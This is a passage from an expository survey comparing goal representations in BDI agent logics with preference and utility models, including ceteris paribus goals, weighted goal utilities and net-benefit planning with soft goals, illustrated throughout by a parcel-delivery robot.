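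Replacing v > x with v ≥ x + 1 requires a minimum gain, which rules out the first series. But a score that satisfies the new formula must eventually pass every limit. The percentage of parcels delivered on time cannot exceed 100, so a robot that knows this cannot have the goal.

Making K an achievement goal has a stranger result. LATER(K) requires K to be false now and true later. If K is false now, the robot reaches some score, today or in the future, that it never beats afterwards. For K to be true later, there must be a day from which the robot eventually beats each day's score. Both can hold only if the robot reaches a peak first and then improves for ever without passing it. A robot with K as an achievement goal would therefore choose only worlds where this happens, which few operators who ask a robot to keep improving would want.

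The robot could instead have K as a plain GOAL, which does not require K to be false now, but it would then lose the stability of a persistent goal.

A persistent goal of K also could not last for ever, because under the assumption of no infinite persistence the robot must at some point lack the goal that K come true later. When the persistent goal ended, the robot would believe either that it will improve for ever or that K will never be true. A plain GOAL of K could last for ever, because the assumption only limits goals that something come true *later*. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent could not intend K permanently, because every intention must end by axiom.

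### Adopting a new goal after each success

The remaining option is a series of goals. If the robot finishes a week with a mean of 40 minutes, it adopts the persistent goal of a weekly mean below 40. If it then gets down to 38, it adopts the goal of a mean below 38. With v as the score again, the rule is:

□∀x(BEL(v = x) ∧ ¬BEL(□¬(v > x)) → P-GOAL(v > x))

Whenever the robot believes its score is x and does not believe a higher score is impossible, it has the persistent goal of reaching a score above x. Each of these goals fits the definition. The series resembles the lumberjack's cuts in Creel and colleagues' example, except that the cuts end when the tree falls.

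Under this rule, the robot always has something further to aim for, but the rule is not itself one of the robot's goals. It specifies when the robot must adopt a goal, while the definition of a persistent goal specifies when an agent may drop one. Like Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies, the rule is an axiom that a designer imposes, and the robot could follow it without having any goal of doing so.

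Any gain, however small, achieves the current goal. From 40 minutes, a mean of 39.9 counts as success just as much as a mean of 30 does. A robot that could have either has no reason in its goal to go for the larger gain. It may also take a shortcut that saves a minute today and thereby miss the chance to learn a much faster route. A minimum gain of one minute would prevent very slow progress, but a robot at 30.9 minutes would then stop trying to reach 30. (A designer could also reward each gain in proportion to its size, but that would be a reward function rather than a goal.)

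The designer also has to take some care in stopping the series. If each goal is relative to the operator's wish for faster deliveries, the robot may drop its current goal when that wish lapses. The rule would then require the robot to adopt the same goal again, unless the designer makes the rule depend on the wish too.

### Maintenance goals

An objective that never finishes looks more like a maintenance goal, such as "stay alive", than an achievement goal, such as "become rich" (both examples are Herzig and Lorini's). Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues note in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* that an agent keeps a maintenance goal even while its condition is true, and may never drop it.

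The definition of a persistent goal does not suit these goals either. If the robot's battery is at 60%, it already believes that the level is above 20%, so this cannot be an achievement goal. The designer could instead use the condition "the level is always above 20%", but the robot would have to believe that this condition is false. It would have to expect the level to fall to 20% or lower at some point, and choose worlds in which the level stays above 20% only from some later time.

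Herzig and Lorini avoid this by weakening the requirement. In their version, when an agent believes that p is true now, intending that p be always true requires only that it not yet believe that p will always be true. The robot no longer has to expect a failure, but it still has to choose worlds in which it eventually becomes certain that the battery will stay above 20% from then on.

Programming systems treat maintenance goals separately. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, list "unachieved" among the properties goals should have, because an agent wastes resources pursuing something that is already true. They point out that the usual test, which ends a goal as soon as its condition is true, does not directly apply to maintenance goals. They suggest adapting the property to each kind of goal, so that the agent plans only when the goal requires it.

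In Thangarajah and colleagues' design, a maintenance goal can be reactive or proactive. With a reactive goal, the agent waits until the condition fails and then adopts a goal of restoring it. With a proactive goal, the agent predicts that the condition will fail and adopts a goal of preventing this. In their example, a rescue robot is searching for survivors of an air crash. With 30 minutes of battery life left and at least 15 minutes of travel ahead, it recharges before resuming its search. *Satisfying Maintenance Goals* (2007) argues that agents need this kind of look-ahead to ensure that their actions do not violate a maintenance goal.

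van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write the reactive kind as □(¬p → ◇p), meaning that whenever p is false, it is true at some later time. This is equivalent to □◇p, "p is true again and again", because at any moment p is either true already or due to become true. A robot whose battery runs flat every afternoon satisfies the formula as long as someone recharges it every night.

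Maintenance goals can last as long as an open-ended objective, but they do not express "more is better". "Keep throughput at ten parcels an hour or more" is met equally by ten and by fifty. "Never let throughput fall" is met by a robot that delivers one parcel an hour for ever. Adding the formula K to the second goal rules out this robot, but not one whose throughput follows the sequence 1 − 1/n.

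### Published types of goal

van Riemsdijk and colleagues reviewed the types of goal that agent programming systems commonly use. They distinguish goals about states from goals about actions, and divide goals about states into those that concern a single state and those that concern several. The table gives the temporal formulas that they suggest, with examples for the delivery robot.

| Type | Formula | Example |
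|---|---|---|
| Achieve | ◇p | Deliver parcel 7 |
| Query | ◇(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(¬p)) | Find out whether the lift works |
| Maintain | □p | Keep the battery above 20% |
| Maintain until | p U q | Keep parcel 7 on board until someone answers the door |
| Maintain reactively | □(¬p → ◇p) | Recharge whenever the battery runs low |
| Perform | ◇done(a) | Ring the doorbell |

None of these types is for optimising. The general definition that van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose does refer to preference, since a goal represents "preferred progressions" of a system that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. But a progression is either preferred or not. In a computational system, a goal is then a set of computations that the agent wants to realise, and any property that picks out such a set could in principle be a goal. "The runs with the lowest mean delivery time" is such a property,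 but it is again the goal of reaching the maximum, and it leaves all the other runs unranked.

*Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) extended the taxonomy with more patterns over time. One example is a personal assistant that has to book a meeting and then ensure that the participants stay available until it takes place. The program first adopts an achieve goal, that the meeting is scheduled and the participants are available. Once this is true, it replaces the goal with a maintain goal that lasts until the meeting. The paper lists five patterns for goals that concern several states and says that the list is not exhaustive. As before, each formula classifies a run of the system as satisfying the goal or not.

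One of the five patterns, □(t → (p U s)), comes close to the rule for adopting a new goal after each success. Every occurrence of the trigger t starts a new period in which p must hold until s. Under the general instructions for running this pattern, the program never drops it, so it can adopt one maintain goal after another indefinitely. But p is the same condition each time, whereas "better than now" needs a new number after every success.

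Braubach and Pokahr object that van Riemsdijk and colleagues' definition is too narrow, because an agent can have a goal it cannot currently pursue. They add *long-term goals*, which the agent expects to be able to act on later, and *interest goals*, which it does not expect to be able to influence, such as a favourite football team winning. These additions change how an agent relates its goals to its actions, but not how it evaluates outcomes, since the team still either wins or does not.

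In Thangarajah and colleagues' notation, perform, achieve and maintain goals each have a success condition and a failure condition, and a goal ends when either becomes true. For "maximise throughput", a designer could set the success condition to "false", since no result completes the objective, and end the goal some other way. The notation would then not specify what makes one result better than another.

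More recent work has broadened the range of goals in other directions. *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Duff, Thangarajah and Harland, 2014) focuses on maintenance goals, and *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) applies the idea to commitments between agents. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* presents a way for agents to choose their next steps when their goals involve both reaching and preserving conditions.

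*Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) says that BDI systems typically treat a goal as either complete or incomplete, and it proposes measures of partial completeness. It cites many earlier systems that attach a utility, priority or preference to goals, usually to help the agent choose a goal to pursue or a plan to carry out. It also describes a BDI agent as choosing plans to achieve its goals or, "more generally", to maximise an objective function. In these systems, the agent optimises when it selects among goals and plans, and the goals themselves are still conditions.

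### Two models that satisfy the same formulas

The encodings and the taxonomies do not prove that every restatement must fail. A more general argument starts from what a model of the logic contains. In Creel's presentation, a model has six components:

- a universe of things, agents and types of event
- a function that assigns each event its agent
- the set of possible worlds
- the belief relation
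- the goal relation
- an interpretation, which determines what each predicate is true of in each world at each time

Suppose the robot's chosen worlds are those in which it carries out plan A or plan B, and we add a ranking of worlds to two otherwise identical copies of the model. The first copy ranks the B-worlds above the A-worlds, and the second reverses this order. Both copies satisfy exactly the same formulas.

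The proof is by induction on the structure of formulas. A simple predicate has the same truth value in both models because the models share the interpretation. HAPPENS and DONE depend on the events in a world, which are the same in both models, and on any tests in the action. "Not", "or" and the quantifiers depend only on the truth values of simpler formulas, which match. BEL(p) and GOAL(p) depend only on the truth value of p in the worlds their relations reach, and the models share both relations. Every other operator, including P-GOAL, is an abbreviation built from these.

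So if the formulas are the whole specification, they do not determine whether the robot should carry out A or B, or how to rank the unchosen worlds, such as those in which it delivers nine parcels and those in which it delivers none. The same proof works for Rao and Georgeff's logic, where INTEND has a relation of its own and the temporal operators depend only on the branches.

Even if the goal relation comes from a ranking of worlds, it records only the resulting choices, and someone has to supply the ranking separately. The chosen worlds would be the best ones that the agent believes possible. Herzig and Lorini describe choice this way, as a set of preferred states within the agent's belief state, and call it a simple case with "no degrees, no orderings". Two rankings with different top worlds would produce different goal relations, so they could satisfy different formulas. Rankings that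 differ only below the top would produce the same choices at that moment. If the top worlds later become impossible, the agent's next choice reveals a little more of the ranking.

The argument also applies to probabilities. Suppose the two models differ only in the probability that plan B ends in a stall, which is 0.1 in one and 0.25 in the other. With the utilities from the earlier example, the operator should choose B in the first model and A in the second. Both models satisfy the same formulas, because BEL depends only on which worlds the robot considers possible.

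### Writing the utility function into the goal

Cohen and Levesque's language is first-order, so it can refer to individual things and say that some or all of them have a property. In the syntax that Creel gives, numerals only state the time, but the universe of things can include numbers, and predicates can compare them. This allows a designer to write the following condition:

∃a∃x(CARRIED-OUT(a) ∧ EU(a, x) ∧ ¬∃b∃y(AVAILABLE(b) ∧ EU(b, y) ∧ y > x))

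In words, the agent has carried out some plan a with expected utility x, and no available plan has a higher expected utility. The robot can have this as a goal. Two models with different utility functions now interpret the predicate EU differently, so they can satisfy different formulas. The argument from two models does not apply, because it requires models that differ only in a ranking outside the interpretation.

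This objection shows that the language can describe maximising. For a single decision with a known list of plans, a robot that achieves this goal acts as an expected-utility maximiser would. But the designer has written the utility function into the content of the goal, and GOAL treats this content like any other condition. If the best plan has an expected utility of 0.9, the condition is false whether the robot carries out a plan worth 0.89 or one worth 0.1. The problem of the second-best plan therefore returns, unless the designer keeps updating the list of available plans.

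The logic does not link the predicate EU to the robot's own choices either. A robot could believe that plan B has the highest expected utility and still have the goal of carrying out plan A. EU could equally represent the preferences of a rival delivery firm. A designer could add an axiom requiring the robot to choose worlds in which it carries out the plan with the highest expected utility. This would be a sensible way to combine the two theories, but the utility function would then determine the goals.

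Some versions of the theory lack even this option. *C&L intention revisited* (Herzig and Longin, 2004) simplifies the theory to a propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. This logic can have separate atomic sentences for "mean ≤ 40" and "mean ≤ 30", but it cannot express a single statement about all levels or all available plans.

### Quantities, rankings and probabilities

Three claims about BDI logics are easily confused: that they cannot express quantities, that they cannot rank outcomes, and that they cannot represent probabilities.

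Contrary to the claim about quantities, the standard first-order logic can express conditions such as "the battery is above 20%" and "the mean is lower than last week's". Even the propositional version can express a fixed list of thresholds. But neither can express how much an agent wants p, because GOAL(p) is either true or false.

As the two models show, the claim about rankings is true of the standard logic's operators, although its predicates can describe a ranking. The claim is not true of every modal logic. Modal logics of preference add a relation that holds between two worlds when one is better than the other, and an operator that uses it, which can mean, for example, "φ is true in some world better than this one". In a world where the robot carries out plan B, "in some better world, the robot carries out plan A" is false if all the B-worlds rank above all the A-worlds, and true if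 the ranking is reversed. With this operator, the two models no longer satisfy the same formulas.

The claim about probabilities is likewise true of the standard operators but not of modal logic in general. Other modal logics assign probabilities to sets of worlds and have operators such as "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 0.9". A logic can also have a preference relation without probabilities. Such a logic could express that B's success is better than A's outcome and that A's outcome is better than a stall, but its formulas would be the same whether the chance of a stall was 0.1 or 0.25.

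## From goals to preferences and utility functions

The simplest way to turn a goal into a utility function is to assign 1 to every outcome in which the goal holds and 0 to every other outcome. Let G be the condition that all ten parcels arrive and the battery stays above 20%. Then:

EU(plan) = 1 × P(G | plan) + 0 × P(not G | plan) = P(G | plan)

An agent that maximises this expected utility chooses the plan most likely to achieve the goal. This already goes beyond the GOAL operator, which does not represent probabilities.

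The two-valued function's ranking of plans can differ from the operator's. With a stall probability of 0.1, plan B ranked above plan A on the operator's own utilities, but the two-valued function scores A at 1 and B at 0.9. It also gives plan C, which delivers nine parcels, the same score as a morning spent in the depot.

In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) report that the plan more likely to succeed always has the higher expected utility only if all successful outcomes have the same utility and all unsuccessful ones have the same lower utility. If one success is better than another, a plan that usually brings the better one can be worth a small risk of failure. Most planning research at the time still judged plans only by whether they achieved the goal. Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with planning algorithms in the proceedings of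 three conferences held between 1992 and 1996, and 55 of them judged plans this way.

### Problems with the two-valued reading

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, had already rejected the two-valued reading for several reasons. One is that a goal in a planning system expresses a commitment as well as a desire. Another is that a function for a single goal gives no guidance on how to combine several goals or trade them off. Wellman and Doyle set commitment aside, referring readers to Cohen and Levesque, and tried to account for desirability alone.

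Their remaining objection is that a goal leaves out everything else the agent cares about. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas. A monkey that attends only to the goal may therefore choose badly, but its behaviour would not seem irrational to anyone who treats the goal as the whole of its preferences.

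Suppose a designer drops the numbers and says only that every outcome with a goal is at least as good as every outcome without it. With two independent goals, this rule cannot rank one partial success above another. If the robot's goals are to deliver parcel 7 and to deliver parcel 8, then delivering only parcel 7 is at least as good as delivering only parcel 8 under the first goal, and the reverse is true under the second, so the two outcomes must be equally good. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, prove that the same happens with any number of independent goals. The rule allows at most three levels of outcome: those that achieve all the goals, some of them, or none, so delivering nine parcels out of ten is no better than delivering one.

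### Goals as preferences, other things equal

Wellman and Doyle instead compare outcomes that differ only in the goal. This is a *ceteris paribus* preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal". They describe each outcome by a list of features, such as whether parcel 7 arrived and whether the battery stayed above 20%. If γ is one of these features and x stands for the values of all the others, the definition is:

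γ is a goal if and only if, for every x, the outcome (γ, x) is at least as good as (¬γ, x), whenever both outcomes are possible.

A *strict* goal also makes the outcome better for at least one x. Delivering parcel 7 is a goal if, whatever else happens, the operator does not prefer that the parcel had stayed on board. An outcome in which parcel 7 arrives and the robot runs down the battery can still be worse than one in which neither happens.

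Wellman and Doyle point out that the approach extends to features with more than two values, such as cost, as long as the designer can order the values by preference. A designer can therefore write "a shorter mean delivery time is better, other things equal" without specifying a time at which the goal is achieved. The persistent goal could not express a direction of improvement without such a target.

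However, the preferences that follow from such statements are incomplete. Suppose the features are the ten deliveries, whether the battery stayed above 20%, and the mean delivery time. Plan B differs from plan A only in having a shorter mean, so B is better. Plan C has a shorter mean than B but delivers one parcel fewer, and the statements do not determine whether the shorter mean or the extra delivery matters more.

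Conflicts between goals remain undecided in the same way. If delivering each of ten parcels is a goal, and everything else is equal, one outcome is guaranteed to be at least as good as another only if it includes every delivery the other does. Delivering parcels 1 to 9 therefore does not have to be better than delivering only parcel 10. Doyle and colleagues prove that when the goals leave two outcomes unranked like this, each outcome is ranked above the other in some preference ordering consistent with all the goals. Goals of this kind rule out some orderings but usually leave many possible.

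Pursuing even a strict goal can be a bad choice, because the definition holds other features fixed, while an action may change several at once. For example, if the only way to deliver parcel 7 is to drain the battery, delivering it may lower the expected utility of the morning.

### Comparing and combining goals

Goals alone don't determine what an agent should do when they conflict, so Doyle and colleagues developed a logic that can compare any two conditions. In this logic, p is desired over q if every outcome with p but not q is at least as good as every outcome with q but not p, when all features that appear in neither p nor q are held fixed. A goal is then a condition desired over its own negation. An operator can also state that delivering parcel 7 is desired over delivering parcel 8, so the robot should deliver parcel 7 if it has time for only one.

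The logic supports some familiar inferences. If p is desired over q, then not-q is desired over not-p. If p and q are separate features and both are goals, then "p and q" and "p or q" are goals too. Transitivity holds for preferences between individual outcomes but fails for preferences between conditions. When one condition implies the other, the definition has nothing to compare and is trivially satisfied. Every condition is therefore desired over "p or not p", and "p or not p" is desired over every condition. If transitivity held in general, every condition would be desired over every other one. Transitivity does hold for single features and their negations.

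The logic does not allow an agent to split a joint goal into its parts, although planning programs often do this. Suppose parcel 7 contains a desk top and parcel 8 contains the legs. The customer ranks the four outcomes from best to worst as follows:

1. both parcels arrive
2. neither arrives
3. only the top arrives
4. only the legs arrive

Delivering both the desk top and the legs is a goal, but delivering either one is not, because the customer would rather have nothing than one without the other. A planner that adopts "deliver parcel 7" as a subgoal, delivers that parcel and then runs out of time will leave the customer with a useless desk top, which is worse than no delivery. Doyle and colleagues give the same preference ordering using abstract letters. They conclude that designers must add assumptions about preferences to justify adopting such a subgoal, or else accept it as a rule of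 thumb.

### How the choice of features affects goals

Whether a condition is a goal also depends on how the designer describes outcomes. In an example from Wellman and Doyle, someone prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If the designer treats "raincoat" and "in the rain" as separate features, neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it off is a goal, because each is worse in some circumstances.

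The designer could instead replace "in the rain" with two features, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". Outside the rain, putting on the raincoat changes both features, so other things are never equal. The only comparisons left are those in the rain, where wearing the raincoat is always better, so wearing it becomes a goal even though the person's preferences have not changed.

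A condition that is a goal in an *exact* description, where every combination of feature values is a possible outcome, is a goal in every other description of the same outcomes. If a condition is not a goal, a designer can rewrite it until it becomes one. For "wearing a raincoat", Wellman and Doyle suggest adding the missing qualification ("wearing a raincoat or not in the rain"), finding the deeper aim ("staying dry"), or limiting the goal to when it is raining.

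A further difficulty is that the features may never vary separately. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, imagine a group in which taller is better and thinner is better, other things equal. The only short person is also the only fat one. These two preferences do not rank the short person below anyone else, because nobody differs from that person in height or weight alone. Doyle and Wellman therefore let the designer specify, for each context, which outcomes count as the same in all other respects.

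Later logics make this choice explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a modal logic by van Benthem, Girard and Roy in which each preference operator lists the sentences to hold fixed. It also describes conditional preference networks (CP-nets), which are widely used in computer science. A CP-net links each feature to the features that affect preferences about it, and a table ranks the feature's values in each case. The table for "raincoat" would have one row for rain and another for dry weather.

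### Ranking outcomes without numbers

Boutilier's *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994) starts with a complete ranking of possible worlds and derives goals from it. Its basic statement is I(B|A), "ideally B, given A", which is true if B holds in all the most preferred worlds where A holds. For example, someone's ideal can be coffee in general, tea if the coffee urn is empty, and coffee if the urn is empty but it is late at night. These statements are consistent because each concerns the best worlds under a different condition.

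This gives the robot a second-best option, which a persistent goal could not provide. When the road closes, the robot looks for the best remaining worlds, which are those where it carries out plan A.

Boutilier adds a separate ranking of worlds by how normal they are, which plays the role of probability. The two rankings have no common scale, so an agent cannot multiply one by the other to get an expected utility and needs a different rule. *Maximin* compares the worst outcomes of the available actions, and *maximax* compares the best. If the robot counts a stall as a possible outcome of plan B, maximin favours A and maximax favours B, whether the chance of a stall is 1% or 40%. Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, move closer to numbers by attaching a degree to each conditional desire, and they let more specific desires override general ones.

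### Constructing numbers from preference statements

Many applications still need numerical utilities. McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, show how to construct them from a set of ceteris paribus statements. They translate each statement into comparisons between complete outcomes, then draw a graph with a point for each outcome and an arrow from the better to the worse outcome in each comparison. A cycle of arrows would mean the statements contradict each other. If there is no cycle, an outcome's position in the graph can supply its utility.

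For example, outcomes may differ in two features, whether the robot delivers parcel 7 and whether it is back by noon. The operator prefers delivery to non-delivery and being back by noon to being late, each with the other feature held equal. These preferences give four arrows, two from the best outcome to the two mixed outcomes and two from the mixed outcomes to the worst.

One utility function counts the steps on the longest path of arrows down from an outcome. Another counts the outcomes below that outcome. A third puts all the outcomes in a single order in which every arrow points down, called a topological sort, and numbers them from the bottom.

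| Outcome | Longest path down | Outcomes below | One topological sort | Another topological sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, back by noon | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Delivered, late | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not delivered, back by noon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not delivered, late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four columns are consistent with what the operator said, but they differ on whether a late delivery is better than returning on time without a delivery. The operator never addressed this, so the choice of algorithm determined the ranking. The last two columns use the same algorithm but rank the two outcomes in opposite orders because of an arbitrary choice within it.

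The functions also differ in how they score outcomes the operator did not mention. Suppose the operator says only that, if the robot delivers parcel 7, being back by noon is better than being late. The longest-path function gives 1 to a punctual delivery and 0 to everything else. McGeachie and Doyle also define a "maximising" function, which measures how far an outcome is from the top of the graph. It gives 0 to a late delivery and 1 to everything else, so leaving the parcel on board scores as well as delivering it on time.

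These utilities are only ordinal, so they cannot determine which option is better under risk. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes in the table has the same expected utility as a guaranteed late delivery under the first column's numbers, but a higher expected utility under the second column's.

The method can also be slow. N yes-or-no features give 2ᴺ outcomes, and McGeachie and Doyle show that just N rules can arrange all of them in a single chain, which has more than a million outcomes when N is 20. Simpler formulas exist for that ordering, and McGeachie and Doyle leave open how hard the general problem is. To improve the method, they propose dividing the features into groups that do not affect each other's utilities, constructing a utility function for each group, and combining the results.

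### A utility model built from goals

Haddawy and Hanks start with numbers and try to keep the structure that makes goals useful to a planner. A goal shows a planning program which actions are relevant, while an arbitrary utility function may only report which of two finished plans is better. They wanted to handle instructions such as "be there by noon, though slightly late is acceptable" and "run these errands, but save fuel". In its simplest form, their utility function is a weighted sum:

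U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ

Each Uᵢ measures how well the agent has satisfied one goal, and its coefficient kᵢ sets the value of that goal relative to the rest. Uᵣ is the *residual* utility, which covers resources such as time, fuel, money and wear on equipment. Setting the coefficients is a separate problem.

The measure for a goal has two parts, degree of satisfaction and time. Satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1. For example, if the goal is to have a block on top of a red block, success scores 1, having it on a block of another colour might score 0.7, and not having it on any block scores 0. The goal has full value at its deadline, loses value after that, and has none after a later point called the horizon.

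Suppose delivering parcel 7 has a coefficient of 10 and a deadline of minute 30, and its value falls in a straight line to zero at minute 50. If the robot delivers it at minute 40, half of the 20-minute period remains:

value = 10 × 1 × (50 − 40) / (50 − 30) = 5

If the robot leaves the parcel with a neighbour at minute 40, and the operator rates this at 0.7 of a proper delivery, the value is 3.5. The straight line follows from a simple assumption about time. If each minute between 30 and 50 carries the same weight, and a delivered parcel stays delivered, a delivery at minute 40 earns the weight of the last ten minutes. (The coefficients in the paper's weighted sum add up to 1, but multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change any choice.)

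The residual term determines when the delivery is no longer worth making, a cut-off that a persistent goal lacks. If a second trip to the fourth floor uses battery charge that the operator values at 3, the robot should make the trip only if it can deliver the parcel before minute 44, when the remaining value falls to 3.

The model can also represent objectives without a fixed target. In one example, a truck has to deliver as many tons of tomatoes as possible, at up to 10 tons an hour. Deliveries count fully from 8 a.m. to noon, then for less and less until midnight. More is always better, but within limits, because the model assumes a best possible amount for each hour and a horizon for the day. A threshold goal needs a different measure. If the aim is to deliver 100 tons and any more would be worthless, the value of another delivery at 7 p.m. depends on how much has already arrived. Haddawy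 and Hanks make the total value a simple sum again by counting only the tons that do not take the total above 100.

For maintenance goals, the function adds up the value of each interval during which the relevant quantity stays constant. A robot whose battery falls below 20% for the last five minutes of the morning can then score better than one whose battery is low from the start. The designer can instead give partial maintenance no value.

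### Independence between goals

Using a weighted sum assumes that the value of one goal does not depend on the others. The exact condition is *additive independence*, which means that preferences between gambles depend only on the probability of each level of each feature, not on how the levels occur together. With the desk, an even chance of receiving both parcels or neither is better than an even chance of receiving only the top or only the legs. Each parcel has a one-half chance of arriving in both gambles, so any weighted sum with a separate term for each parcel gives them the same expected utility.

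Haddawy and Hanks also give a version with products of the Uᵢ, which needs a weaker condition called mutual utility independence: the agent's preferences between gambles on any group of goals must not depend on how well it satisfies the rest. The desk still violates this condition, because receiving the top is good with the legs and bad without them. They solve this by making the two deliveries components of a single goal, where each combination of components can have any value, as they do with "have the truck fueled and loaded by 7 a.m."

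Goals can be hard to achieve together and still be independent in value. If the only road to the depot is muddy, the truck cannot be both clean and at the depot. The muddy road affects the probabilities of the outcomes but not how much the operator values having the truck clean or having it at the depot.

Separating the goals also makes planning easier. PYRRHUS, a planning system that Williamson and Hanks introduced in 1994, searches for the best plan using a restricted version of the model and assumes that the results of actions are certain. For an unfinished plan, it calculates the most that each goal and the resources could still contribute. Suppose the robot's planner has found a complete plan worth 4 and is considering a partial plan in which parcel 7 cannot arrive before minute 44. If parcel 7 is the only goal and using resources can only lower the score, every completion of the partial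 plan is worth at most 3, so the planner can discard them all without working out the details. Another system, DRIPS, starts with abstract plans, calculates a range of expected utility for each, and narrows the ranges as it adds detail.

Wellman and Doyle had reservations about assigning a fixed amount of utility to each goal. They accepted that doing so is consistent with the ceteris paribus reading, but argued that it commits the designer to far more than people ordinarily mean when they state a goal. For example, someone who wants parcels 7 and 8 delivered has not said that parcel 7 is worth 2.5 times as much as parcel 8.

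### Net-benefit planning and soft goals

Planning research adopted fixed values anyway, in a form known as *net-benefit planning*. A *hard* goal is one that every acceptable plan must achieve. A *soft* goal is optional and has a value. The net benefit of a plan is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions:

u(π) = Σ u(p) − c(π), where the sum covers the soft goals p that plan π achieves

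A planner for this problem seems to have two linked tasks, choosing which soft goals to pursue and finding a low-cost way to achieve them. Keyder and Geffner (2014) prove in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that the planner can treat both tasks as one ordinary problem of finding the lowest-cost plan.

For every soft goal p, the method adds an artificial hard goal p′. After the real plan ends, the planner must achieve p′ with one of two actions: *collect*, which has zero cost but requires p to be true, or *forgo*, which requires p to be false and has a cost equal to the value of p. An *end* action separates the two phases, so the planner cannot collect the value of a goal and then make that goal false.

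The total cost of the extended plan is the cost of the real actions plus the value of every soft goal missed. The value missed equals the value of all the soft goals minus the value achieved. Therefore:

cost of extended plan = (total value of all soft goals) − (net benefit of original plan)

The total value is the same for every plan, so the extended plan with the lowest cost comes from the plan with the highest net benefit. Suppose parcel 7 is worth 10 and its trip costs 3, while parcel 8 is worth 4 and its trip costs 6.

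| Deliveries | Value achieved | Cost of trips | Net benefit | Cost of extended plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Parcel 7 only | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Parcel 8 only | 4 | 6 | −2 | 16 |
| Both | 14 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The last two columns always add up to 14, and delivering only parcel 7 is best by either measure. The same method works for soft goals that combine several conditions and for penalties on conditions to avoid.

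Keyder and Geffner tested the method on problems from the International Planning Competition. The first test used planners that guarantee the best plan. The winner of the 2008 net-benefit competition solved 71 of 180 problems, while an ordinary cost-minimising planner solved 78 of the converted versions. The second test used planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best, on 110 problems. The cost-minimising planner LAMA found the best or equal best plan for nearly 90% of them, and the strongest specialised planner did so for 34 problems. An earlier comparison had favoured the specialised approach, which Keyder and Geffner attribute partly to a poor search method in the cost-based planner it used.

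The proof removes soft goals as a separate kind of goal, but the costs of the *forgo* actions still encode the preferences. A planner that only checked whether a plan achieved all the hard goals would accept all four plans in the table. The result therefore does not reduce preferences to the kind of goals found in BDI logic, since the agent must still minimise a quantity.

The attempt to restate "minimise the mean delivery time" as a separate persistent goal for every level failed, but a designer can repair it by making each level a soft goal worth 1. If the levels run from 40 minutes down to 21, plan A achieves one of them and plan B achieves eleven. Impossible levels don't affect the comparison, because every plan loses the same amount for missing them. But the list must end somewhere, and the robot gains nothing by improving beyond the last level or by saving half a minute if that doesn't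 reach the next level.

### Current work on soft goals

Soft goals remain a standard part of planning. *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) classifies the objectives of practical planning problems by whether they are soft or hard, and also by whether they require the best solution or only a satisfactory one. A building management system might have a soft goal of keeping the offices clean and a quantitative subgoal of keeping the temperature between 15 and 20 degrees.

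Some recent research accounts for the time an agent spends planning. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that must decide, as time passes, which unfinished plan to work on and whether to keep looking for a better one. The planner defines the cost of a plan as the value of the soft goals left unachieved.

In their example, the planner has time to develop only one of two unfinished plans. The safe one is certain to produce a plan with a cost of 15. The risky one has an equal chance of producing a plan with a cost of 5 or producing nothing, and having no plan has a cost of 100. The expected costs are 15 and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 52.5, so the planner should develop the safe one. If the planner already has a usable plan with a cost of 20, it can use that plan if the risky one fails. The risky option's expected cost is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 ×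 20 = 12.5, which makes it the better choice.

Coles and colleagues' system keeps a separate estimate for each of several sets of soft goals that an unfinished plan might achieve. They report results for six problems on which the system and a simpler planner differed. The system achieved more soft goals on five and fewer on one. On the problem with the largest difference, it achieved every soft goal, while the simpler planner missed an average of 11.6. These were selected cases in a short paper, so they do not show how often the method helps.

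### What the designer must supply

All of these models require a list of features, and anything not on the list is left out. If no feature records whether the robot blocks a fire exit while it waits for the lift, two plans that differ only in this get the same utility. The list must also separate outcomes finely enough for "other things equal" to have the intended meaning, as the raincoat example shows.

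The designer then has to obtain the preferences from someone. Boutilier notes that a full numerical calibration takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, which is 1,024 for ten yes-or-no features. A weighted sum over the same ten features needs only nine ratios between coefficients. This saving depends on the features being independent in value, and the number of independence conditions to check also grows quickly. Haddawy and Hanks say that in practice an analyst asks about preferences at a few points, then confirms the pattern with general questions. A customer who answers questions about desk tops and desk legs separately could easily mislead an analyst.

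Goals that lose value over time also need a horizon and a rate of decline, and decisions under risk need probabilities for the outcomes of each plan. Statements such as "shorter is better" specify none of these, nor how much delay one more parcel is worth. The operator must decide that trade-off before the robot can choose between plans B and C.

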